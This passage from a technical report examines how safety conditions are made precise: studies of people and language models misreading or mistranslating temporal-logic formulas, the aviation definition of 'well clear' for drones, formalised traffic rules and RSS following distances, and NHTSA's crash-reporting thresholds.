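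## Tests of how well people and language models write and check formulas

Someone has to write each rule that a shield or monitor enforces, and should check that it means what its author intended. Researchers have tested how well people do both, using propositions with little ambiguity, such as "the red light is on" or a robot's position on a grid. The participants could not make definition or detection errors, but many still got the formulas wrong.

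### How people misread LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report four rounds of tests run over two years. They first collected typical mistakes from 90 students in an applied logic course. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

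| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

One question asked for a formula that says the red light is on at exactly one step, which need not be the first. A common answer was

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

This appears to say that the light comes on at some step and never again. But the trace {red}, {}, {red}, {}, {}, … also satisfies it. At step 2 the light is on and it stays off afterwards, which is all the formula requires, although the light was also on at step 0. F accepts any suitable step, and people had assumed that it picks the first step at which the light is on. A correct answer is

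¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

which keeps the light off until its only step. Two formal-methods researchers and fifteen students made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a robotics paper and in research talks. If a company wrote "enter the crossing exactly once" in this way, its delivery robot could enter any number of times.

In slides about the study, Greenman and colleagues show another wrong answer, F red ∧ G (red → G ¬red). No trace can satisfy this formula. G includes the present step, so the light would have to be on and off at once.

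Other misreadings recurred across the groups:

| Misreading | Example |
|---|---|
| "Until" does not require the awaited event | People accept *red* U *blue* when blue never comes on |
| "Until" forbids overlap | People think red must go off when blue comes on |
| "Always" goes without saying | People write *red* → X ¬*red* for a rule about every red light |
| "Eventually" goes without saying | People accept the formula *red* when red comes on later |
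| "And" means "and then" | People write *x* ∧ *y* when *y* should hold one step after *x* |

Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 later ones misread "until" in the first of these ways. Someone who misreads it this way could write the robot's crossing rule with the strong "until" and not realise that a broken lamp would violate it. In the writing task, the most common error was leaving out "always", and every question had at least one answer with this error. Without "always", a rule may apply only to the first step of the trip.

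A formula that permits too much is more dangerous than one that forbids too much, because forbidding too much causes false alarms, which attract attention. *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of novices' exercises in the modelling language Alloy, found that about 15% of the formulas with temporal operators were too permissive without also being too restrictive, compared with around 7% in simpler kinds of logic.

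### Checking whether a rule guarantees success

Many papers recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none had tested its formulas on people other than its authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring a flag home. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification that limited blue's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, and could choose from three answers:

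- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because it allows a plan that loses.

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the question pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. This bias matters for safety because the check is meant to find specifications that allow a loss. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. There were only 13 of them, so the estimate for experts is rough.

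The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results. The harder part was probably working out everything that a rule allows.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether drawing example paths helps people check specifications. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. The blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

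| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. But each group had only about 14 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud test. The standard error of the difference between two groups this small is nearly 6 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

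The drawn paths suggest why the exercise helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three winning paths cannot show that every path wins. One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and looked for ways that could happen. A synthesis program uses the same worst-case reasoning when it treats the environment as an opponent.

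The 45% and the 65% cannot be compared directly, because random guessing gives 33% with three answers to choose from and 50% with two. A simple correction is to divide the gain over guessing by the largest possible gain, which gives about 18% for the first study and 30% for the second. This doesn't show that the second group understood STL better. The correction assumes that people guess evenly, which the first group did not. The second study also left out those who gave up, and it used a different game and longer formulas. It did not confirm the bias towards "valid", since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy.

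### Translating English by machine

Language models can write formulas from English, but an exact comparison with the answer key would reject correct formulas that are written differently. For example, ¬F *collision* and G ¬*collision* both mean that a collision never happens. Most recent tests therefore use a program to check whether the two formulas are equivalent, meaning that no trace satisfies one and violates the other.

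This check requires both formulas to use the same propositions. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers a related logic about what groups of agents can achieve, accepts exact matches and sends all other answers to a language-model judge, because a correct answer may give a proposition or a group a different name. The judge can recognise this, but it can also make mistakes. Another option is to test a formula on one trace that should satisfy it and one that should not, although a wrong formula can pass both tests.

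*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* tested the steps of translation separately. NL2TL, a small model trained for the task, got the logic right whenever the propositions were already marked in the sentence. The next step was to match phrases to the names used in a simulated world, such as "long chair" to *bench*. GPT-4.1 mini matched every phrase in a sentence correctly in at most 60% of cases in one scenario and 13% in another, and NL2TL's accuracy over the whole task fell to between 46% and 60%.

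In this test, finding the right names was harder than getting the logic right, but the benchmark contains only 43 patterns of formula. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) randomly generated a more varied set of 1,475 formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) test systems that add grammar checks to a language model, and *LTLGuard* works with small models.

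| Test | System | Formulas with the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract propositions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract propositions | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% |
| Bayat and colleagues, robot among coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL*, its own test set | *NeuroNL2LTL* | 28% |
| *LTLGuard*, its own test set | Mistral-7B alone | 7% |
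| *LTLGuard*, its own test set | Mistral-7B with *LTLGuard* | about 40% |

The test sets differ too much to rank the systems. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas needed larger automata, contained more symbols or nested more temporal operators. The length of the English sentence mattered less. Few companies would write rules as complicated as some of these random formulas, which have up to 80 symbols, so the 68% probably understates how well the models handle ordinary rules.

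A grammatically valid formula often has the wrong meaning. With *NeuroNL2LTL*, 94% of the formulas were well formed, but only 28% were correct. Checking only whether the program accepts a formula would therefore miss most of the errors.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports better results for general-purpose models, which translated most of the written requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. The models did well when a sentence had a clear trigger, response and period of time, even if people had rated it as hard. But for one requirement, they often wrote "if … then" in the wrong direction. For the delivery robot, "enter only if the light is green" means G (*enter* → *green*). The reversed formula, G (*green* → *enter*), requires the robot to be in the crossing whenever the light is green and allows it to enter on red.

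Bayat and colleagues also connected their translator to a program that builds controllers. The program found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle, and every controller it found satisfied its formula. The simulator supplied exact labels for the coloured regions, so most failures occurred in translating English into a formula.

### When the sentence is ambiguous

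Some of these errors come from ambiguous English. Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that blue is on now or later. Some students took it to mean that blue is off now and will change, and wrote ¬*blue* ∧ F *blue*. Greenman and colleagues counted this as a reasonable variant rather than a misconception. Such answers fell from 18 in the second round to one in the third, in which the researchers took part. The third round's clearer wording may explain the drop.

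In a prompt by Bayat and colleagues, one of the example answers translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as *prop_1* → G *prop_2*. If *prop_1* is "a person falls" and *prop_2* is "the robot stays still", this formula requires the robot to stay still only if the person falls at the very first step. Most people would mean G (*fall* → G *still*), which applies whenever someone falls, but automatic scoring against an answer key like this one would mark that formula wrong.

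Bayat and colleagues had a person review the paraphrases that every model had failed to translate. As a result, they rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points. Some of the apparent translation errors were therefore due to faulty test sentences. The review could only raise scores, because every model had scored zero on the sentences reviewed.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications* handles some ambiguous sentences by requiring the answer to contain every admissible reading. This works for a benchmark, but a robot needs one rule, so someone has to ask whoever wrote the requirement which reading they meant.

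Bayat and colleagues built a system that turns the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the result before it builds a controller. They leave testing the effect of this step to future work. The English version contains words such as "until", so users who misunderstand the operator may confirm a formula they don't want.

### Formulas learned from demonstrations

People can also show a program what they want by supplying traces of good and bad behaviour. The program then searches for a short formula that the good traces satisfy and the bad ones violate. Many formulas usually fit, and the shortest may not be the intended one. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) therefore lets users restrict the form of the formula, while *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) adds explanations in ordinary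 language.

Most learning programs assume that the labels in the traces are correct. The program in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for a few wrong ones. For each recorded trace, the program lists every trace that differs from it by at most k labels. With two propositions, two steps and k = 1, there are five candidates: the original and four with one label changed. The program then searches for a short formula that fits at least one candidate for as many recorded traces as possible.

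They tested it on an air-conditioning rule, which says that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step:

G ((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC)

In three of four tests, the program learned G (*AC* → *occupied*), which means that the air conditioning runs only in occupied rooms. This reverses the direction of the intended rule and leaves out the temperature. A controller that never switched the air conditioning on would satisfy the learned formula and leave people in a hot room. The fourth test produced a convoluted formula that was no closer to the intended rule.

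Fahim and colleagues tested a new program on small artificial examples, and it recovered part of the intended rule in most of them. An older program that assumes correct labels did worse. In one test, with at most one wrong label per trace, the older program learned "always x" when the true rule was "never x". In such cases a detection error in the demonstrations becomes an error in the formula, and repairing the sensor later does not correct it. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

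### Whether patterns, examples and tools help

The human studies used plain propositions with known values, so people's errors reflect difficulty with the logic, or at least with working out what a formula allows. This is clearest in Greenman and colleagues' questions about coloured lights. In the grid games, some people may have understood the formula but overlooked a route.

Defenders of temporal logic can reply that few engineers write important rules alone, from memory and without software. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no solver to test their answers, and none of the studies examined teams such as the committees that write safety standards. When the goal is precise, as in the grid games, a program can search for a losing path, so nobody has to do it by eye. But Hurley and colleagues used a precise goal only so that they could mark the answers. It stood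 in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as "complete the task safely".

Ready-made patterns are another remedy. Greenman and colleagues point to catalogues of templates drawn from industrial examples and hundreds of robot missions. An author picks a template and fills in the propositions. The evidence that this prevents errors is indirect and comes from language models, which do best on requirements with a regular structure. Clearer notation may also help. Students misused an operator called "after" because in English the word connects two events, and results seemed to improve when the course renamed it "next_state". The study also led the developers of Alloy to change a rule that had let some malformed formulas pass as valid. Greenman and colleagues also offer a free online tutor for LTL.

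The evidence that examples help people is mixed. Hurley and colleagues' participants were not clearly helped by drawing their own paths, but people are fairly good at judging a single trace that someone else has chosen. In Greenman and colleagues' tests, about 11% of the 728 answers to such questions showed a misreading, far below the error rates for writing formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a specification, or asking people to choose between several specifications. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find paths that only just satisfy a specification, since these are likely to include the cases the specification's writer overlooked.

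*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds a method on such choices. In its example, a user accepts a trace in which a robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. The user adds that a delivery should follow every pickup. G (*pickup* → F *deliver*) is too weak, because F also allows a delivery at the same step as the pickup, so the program tries G (*pickup* → F X *deliver*). It then looks for a trace on which this formula and another candidate give different results, and finds one with two pickups before a single delivery. The user rejects that trace, which rules out the formula.

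Users of this method avoid the misreadings above because they do not have to read or write temporal logic. They still need to know which behaviour they want, and the traces they see consist of labels. If the delivery robot's *collision* label does not cover contact with a shopping bag, a trip in which the robot hits a bag will look harmless to the user too.

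## How aviation and road traffic turned unsafe into measurable conditions

Engineers who need a condition for "too close" or "crash" can sometimes take one from a regulator or a standards body. Flight and traffic rules predate automated vehicles, and people have long applied them by judgement, but software needs numbers, so institutions have had to choose some.

### "Well clear" as a judgement

US flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to remain "well clear" of them, but leave the distance to the pilot. Pilots on board look out of the window and apply "a subjective judgment of safe separation", as Rorie, Monk and colleagues put it in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*.

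A drone's pilot sits on the ground and cannot look out for other aircraft, so the drone needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds them with radar or radio and warns the pilot in time to turn away. The system needs an exact condition for when to warn. Regulators need one too, because they judge these systems by how much they reduce the risk of collision. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, point out that nobody can calculate this reduction without a numerical definition of the separation the system should maintain.

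A workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described "well clear" as a distance that would not normally cause either aircraft to start an emergency manoeuvre. Johnson and colleagues add that the distance should be large enough not to alarm other pilots or set off controllers' alerts, but small enough not to disrupt traffic.

### The near mid-air collision

Aviation already had a numerical definition of a much closer approach, the near mid-air collision (NMAC), which occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 metres) apart vertically. These limits form a fixed cylinder around each aircraft. Speed and direction make no difference, so two aircraft 400 feet apart at the same height are in an NMAC whether they are flying towards each other or side by side.

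The near mid-air collision (NMAC) is useful for counting dangerous events, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. At a relative speed of 200 feet per second, an aircraft covers 500 feet in 2.5 seconds. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* (Chen, Gill and colleagues) simulates a remote pilot who takes 5 seconds to notice an alert and plan a turn, 11 seconds to agree it with air traffic control and 3 seconds to enter the command.

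### From a phrase to a formula

The US government's Science and Research Panel therefore looked for a definition that included time as well as distance. The simplest measure of time is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. This measure fails when the aircraft are close together and approaching slowly. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart that close at 5 feet per second have 200 seconds left by this measure, but if one of them turns, they could collide much sooner.

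The panel borrowed a remedy from TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. "Modified tau" measures the time to a protected distance D instead of the time to contact. For two approaching aircraft with horizontal distance r and closing speed c, it is

τ = (r² − D²) / (r · c) if r > D, and τ = 0 otherwise

Modified tau on its own would also raise an alarm for a fast aircraft that will pass several miles away. The definition therefore includes the predicted miss distance m, which is how close the aircraft will come horizontally if both keep flying straight at constant speed. Two aircraft lose well clear when three conditions hold at once:

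- The predicted miss distance m is below 4,000 feet (about 1.2 kilometres).
- The present height difference h is below 450 feet (137 metres).
- Modified tau, with D = 4,000 feet, is below 35 seconds.

As a formula in signal temporal logic, the requirement is

G ¬(m < 4000 ∧ h < 450 ∧ τ < 35)

RTCA, which develops standards for aviation equipment, included this definition in its 2017 standard for detect-and-avoid systems. The FAA issued matching technical orders the same year.

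### One encounter in numbers

Suppose a drone and a small aeroplane are flying level, one 300 feet above the other. Their relative speed is 200 feet per second (118 knots), and if neither turns, they will pass 3,000 feet apart. The table shows the encounter until they pass.

| Horizontal distance | Time until they pass | Modified tau | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,250 ft | 44 s | 39.8 s | Well clear |
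| 7,800 ft | 36 s | 31.1 s | Well clear lost |
| 5,000 ft | 20 s | 11.3 s | Well clear lost |
| 3,000 ft | 0 s | 0 s | Well clear lost |

At 7,800 feet the closing speed is only about 185 feet per second, because the aeroplane is not heading straight for the drone. Modified tau is therefore

(7,800² − 4,000²) / (7,800 × 184.6) ≈ 31.1 seconds

The height difference and miss distance are below their limits throughout, so the aircraft lose well clear when τ falls below 35 seconds, at a distance of about 8,400 feet. They never come near the limits for an NMAC. A pilot who saw the other aircraft pass more than half a mile away might not think it had come too close.

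A detection error could change the result under the same definition. If the radar measured the relative speed as 175 feet per second instead of 200, modified tau at 7,800 feet would be 35.6 seconds, and the system would report that the aircraft were still well clear. The alerting software that Chen and colleagues used allows for such errors separately. It multiplies the 4,000 feet by 1.52 and bases its warnings on a predicted miss distance of 6,080 feet. This buffer also guards against aircraft that turn unexpectedly.

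### Where the numbers came from

The panel tuned the thresholds in two candidate definitions until each definition had an "unmitigated" NMAC risk of 1.5%. Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019) describes this kind of risk target as the probability of an NMAC given a loss of well clear. At 1.5%, if 1,000 pairs of aircraft lost well clear and nobody reacted, about 15 pairs would go on to have an NMAC. The panel estimated this probability with a statistical model of how aircraft fly under visual flight rules, based on radar recordings.

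The same target allowed quite different definitions. The table applies both candidates to the encounter above, along with RTCA's definition and a later proposal.

| Definition | Distance limit | Height limit | Time limit | At 9,250 ft | At 7,800 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's 6,000-foot candidate | 6,000 ft | 475 ft, or less than 20 s until the heights match | 30 s | Lost | Lost |
| Panel's 4,000-foot candidate | 4,000 ft | 700 ft | 35 s | Well clear | Lost |
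| RTCA's 2017 standard | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s | Well clear | Lost |
| Later proposal without a time limit | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | None | Well clear | Well clear |

RTCA's version differs from the panel's 4,000-foot candidate only in the height limit. According to Johnson and colleagues, 450 feet is just below the 500 feet that controllers accept between aircraft under visual and instrument flight rules. With a limit of 700 feet, a drone could have lost well clear while a controller considered it properly separated. The change came from existing practice, not the collision model. It probably also raised the risk above 1.5%, because the encounters it removed had the most height between the aircraft, and few of these would have ended within 100 feet.

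TCAS II also influenced the thresholds. If a drone comes close enough to another aircraft, TCAS issues an instruction to that aircraft's crew to climb or descend. Chen and colleagues explain that RTCA wanted drones to turn away before this happened, so its definition had to cover most of the region in which TCAS gives such instructions. NASA's *Overview of ACES Simulation for Evaluating SARP Well-Clear Definitions* lists TCAS limits of 25 seconds and 3,342 feet at altitudes of 5,000 to 10,000 feet, both within RTCA's limits. Above 20,000 feet, the TCAS distance rises to 6,683 feet, which exceeds RTCA's limit.

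### Later revisions

TCAS cannot detect aircraft without transponders, so the part of the definition designed around TCAS has no benefit in encounters with those aircraft. A smaller region would also help drones that are too small to carry a powerful radar, since their detection range is shorter. Chen and colleagues compared four smaller regions for these encounters, with distance limits of 1,500 to 2,500 feet and time limits of 0 to 25 seconds. All kept the height limit of 450 feet.

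The two main candidates had an unmitigated risk of 5%, which Chen and colleagues call "desirable", although the panel had earlier aimed for 1.5%. The smallest had a risk of 7%, which they call "risky". (Their paper describes this risk as the chance of violating the definition. That cannot be right, because a smaller region would then have a lower risk.)

Chen and colleagues simulated a million encounters for each of two classes of drone. For small drones with perfect sensors, all four candidate definitions of "well clear" reduced near mid-air collisions about as well as RTCA's much larger definition, with no statistically significant differences. The researchers preferred the 2,200-foot definition without a time limit because of how it affected alerts. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, active-duty drone pilots tried two candidates in a simulator,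 with a radar that detected aircraft at up to 3.5 nautical miles.

The panel chose different limits again for small drones that meet manned aircraft. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safe separation defined* reports them as 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, subject to further validation. The numerical definition of "well clear" therefore depends on the size of the drone and on what equipment the other aircraft carries.

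### German traffic rules in temporal logic

Researchers have tried to formalise traffic rules that legislators wrote for people. Germany's Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), for example, requires drivers to keep a large enough distance from the vehicle in front. Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues translated motorway rules into metric temporal logic in 2020 and intersection rules in 2022. This logic adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Research on learned driving, including *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), now draws on both papers.

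The rule about distance, R_G1, also appears in *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions and a verifier checks them. Its designers formalised the rules because a model might interpret them inconsistently if they were only written in its prompt. With "ego" as the automated car, the basic rule is

G (precedes(other, ego) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, other))

It has two predicates, which are propositions about particular vehicles:

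- *precedes* is true when the other vehicle is in front of the automated car.
- *keeps_safe_distance* is true when the gap between them is larger than d_safe, a distance calculated from both speeds and the automated car's reaction time.

The logic consists of one "always" and one "if … then", and nearly all the difficulty lies in defining the predicates. A programmer has to decide whether *precedes* applies to a car that is halfway into the lane, even though *SanDRA* calls the predicate's meaning self-explanatory. For *keeps_safe_distance*, someone has to choose a reaction time and make assumptions about braking.

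Once researchers have made these assumptions, they can prove properties of a predicate. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that Rizaldi and Althoff checked the StVO's safe distance with a theorem prover and also formalised parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The survey found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules at the time. Many existing formalisations covered basic rules, such as speed limits and staying in lane, but omitted more elaborate ones, such as those for overtaking or merging in turn.

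Other traffic rules may be easier than the safe-distance rule. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) argues that people can apply traffic rules reliably because the rules depend on how roads and vehicles are arranged, not on comparing speeds accurately. This is plausible for a rule about who goes first at a junction, where a map provides much of the information needed. The safe-distance rule is an exception, because drivers have to judge both speed and distance.

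### A distance formula with adjustable assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, states its assumptions as parameters. For two cars in the same lane, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) derives the safe distance from a worst case:

1. The car in front, at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at rate b_max. It travels v_f² / (2b_max) before it stops.
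2. The car behind, at speed v_r, takes time ρ to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at rate a_max during this time.
3. The car behind then brakes at rate b_min, which is gentler than b_max, until it stops.

The safe distance is the distance that the rear car travels minus the distance that the front car travels, or zero if the result is negative:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a_max · ρ² + (v_r + a_max · ρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

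If the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response" of braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds. The condition and response together work much like a shield with a fixed fallback action. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on. In the head-on case, both cars must brake, so they share responsibility.

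*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. It uses ρ = 0.6 s, a_max = 5 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². For two cars travelling at 100 km/h, the formula gives a minimum safe following distance of 48 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safe distance at 100 km/h | Is a gap of 40 metres safe? |
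|---|---|---|
| Values used for highD | 48 m | No |
| Response time of 1 second | 72 m | No |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 88 m | No |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 m | Yes |

Every row uses the same cars and the same formula, with different parameter values. To make RSS binding, a regulator would have to choose these values, which would determine whether an ordinary gap on a motorway was legal. The proof holds for any values, so it gives no basis for choosing them.

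The highD study set b_min without measuring brakes, choosing a value that made the safe distance roughly match a German rule of thumb, "half the speedometer", which recommends 50 metres at 100 km/h. This makes the result sensible to a German driver, but it also means the formula is partly justified by the custom it was meant to make precise.

Recorded drivers sometimes follow more closely than the RSS distance allows. To find dangerous situations in highD, the study selected pairs of cars whose gap fell below that distance at some point. This selection does not show how often this happens, because it leaves out pairs that kept their distance. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that many people drive too close or that the RSS parameters are stricter than what people mean by a safe distance.

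A driver can also lose the safe distance through no fault of their own. If another car cuts in, the basic version of R_G1 above is violated immediately, although the automated car has done nothing. RSS separates the dangerous situation from the blame for it. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to keep a car from causing an accident, not from ever being in one. If the cars collide, the party that failed to make the proper response is responsible.

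G ¬*collision* is a stricter requirement than RSS, because a car that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light violates G ¬*collision* but can comply fully with RSS. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), collisions would not occur if everyone followed the rules, but an automated car will share the road with people who do not.

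### What counts as a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, needed a definition of "crash" to decide which events companies must report. Its Standing General Order has applied since 2021 to companies that make or operate automated vehicles. It also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

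The order defines a crash as "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property, if the impact causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example when it brakes suddenly, the car behind swerves into a wall, and someone alleges that the braking contributed.

Only some crashes require a report. The system must have been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it. A company must report the crash within five days if:

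- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment,
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user,
- an airbag deploys, or
- a tow truck removes a vehicle, if the automated system needs no constant supervision.

For automated vehicles, a company must file a monthly report on a less serious crash if the property damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only crashes in which its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The previous version required a report for any injury or property damage, as the law firm Buchalter explains in *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). The table applies both versions to invented events. Unless noted, nobody is hurt, no airbag deploys and no vehicle needs towing.

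| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A car bumps into a stationary automated car and causes $600 of damage | Report | No report |
| The same bump causes $1,500 of damage | Report | Monthly report |
| The automated car scrapes a post and causes $200 of damage | Report | Monthly report |
| A car bumps into the automated car, causes $600 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that needs no hospital visit | Report | No report |
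| The automated car knocks over a cyclist | Report | Report within five days |

*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by another law firm, Sidley, gives an example like the bump in the first row. The damage to the vehicle would be the same under either version, but the statistics would no longer include the event.

### What the new threshold does to the counts

The amendment mainly removes reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one, and there could be many of these. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes reported up to June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the automated system engaged. We cannot calculate from these figures how many reports the amendment removes, because they do not include the number of crashes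 that caused less than $1,000 of damage.

The total number of reports does not show the effect either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with automated vehicles in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly involving property damage. The count nearly doubled in the year the rule became narrower, but growth had begun before the change. Wiacek's data contain 434 crashes of light vehicles in the first half of 2025, compared with 495 in all of 2024. The amendment also removed most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. Comparing the years before and after it therefore mixes changes in traffic, fleet size and reporting.

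The choice of threshold can matter even more in safety research. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) combined reports from both versions into 2,450 distinct incidents and counted how many were serious under different definitions.

| Definition of a serious crash | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or any vehicle towed | 1,052 | 42.9% |
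| The same, but towing counts only for the other vehicle | 384 | 15.7% |
| The same, without towing | 319 | 13.0% |

In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Jang attributes the difference to operators collecting vehicles that cannot resume driving by themselves, even when they have little damage. Towing is a reasonable sign of a serious crash for an ordinary car, but for a robotaxi it also reflects how the company runs its fleet. Towing is one of NHTSA's criteria for a five-day report, so the number of these reports also depends partly on how companies run their fleets.

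None of the counts can be compared between companies without mileage figures, which companies do not have to supply, according to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a count of incidents therefore reflects a fleet's size and where it operates as well as how safely it drives. NHTSA wants the reports for another purpose, to find possible defects early enough to investigate them.

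### Objections to the definition

In March 2026, the head of Robo Shepherd asked NHTSA to change its definition of "crash". In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026) called it a loaded term that covers many events manufacturers cannot influence, and gave the example of a stationary vehicle.

NHTSA kept the definition, which it says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) is broad and objective so that companies do not have to judge for themselves whether an incident qualifies. It deals with minor bumps through the reporting thresholds, and says that its investigations have relied less on reports of such bumps. It also refused to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies. Under the present thresholds, it expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA plans to turn the order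 into a permanent regulation, so the thresholds could change again.

A broad definition of an impact removes some judgement, but the thresholds still require some. A company has to estimate whether repairs will cost more than $1,000, often before any repairs have begun.

The order also leaves unclear how to treat the delivery robot's contact with a shopping bag. It covers motor vehicles for use on roads, so it might not apply to the robot. If its definition of a crash did apply, the contact would not be a crash if nothing in the bag broke and nobody was hurt. But it would be a crash if the pedestrian claimed that it broke a jar, because an allegation is enough. Whether the crash had to be reported within five days would then depend on whether hitting a bag in someone's hand counts as hitting the person.

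### Who chose, and what remained open

| Condition | Who chose it | Basis for the numbers | What remained a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well clear | Research panel, RTCA and the FAA | Simulated encounters, TCAS limits, controllers' practice | How many losses of well clear may lead to an NMAC |
| Safe distance in R_G1 | Researchers who interpreted German law | Legal analysis and the physics of braking | Reaction time, braking, when a car is "in front" |
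| RSS distance | Whoever applies it | Physics; for highD, also a rule of thumb | All the parameters |
| Reportable crash | NHTSA | Experience with thousands of reports, and the cost of filing them | Expected damage, what counts as contributing |

The definitions also differ in when a machine can evaluate them. A drone can calculate several times a second whether it is well clear, and a car can do the same for its RSS distance, so a shield could use either as a label. NHTSA's definition depends on facts that emerge later, such as a hospital visit or a claim for damages, so it suits a regulator reviewing past events but can't be evaluated in time for a controller to act on it. Engineers who want to prevent reportable crashes therefore need a different condition that they can measure beforehand, and have to show that it predicts those crashes.

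## Records of deployed automated vehicles

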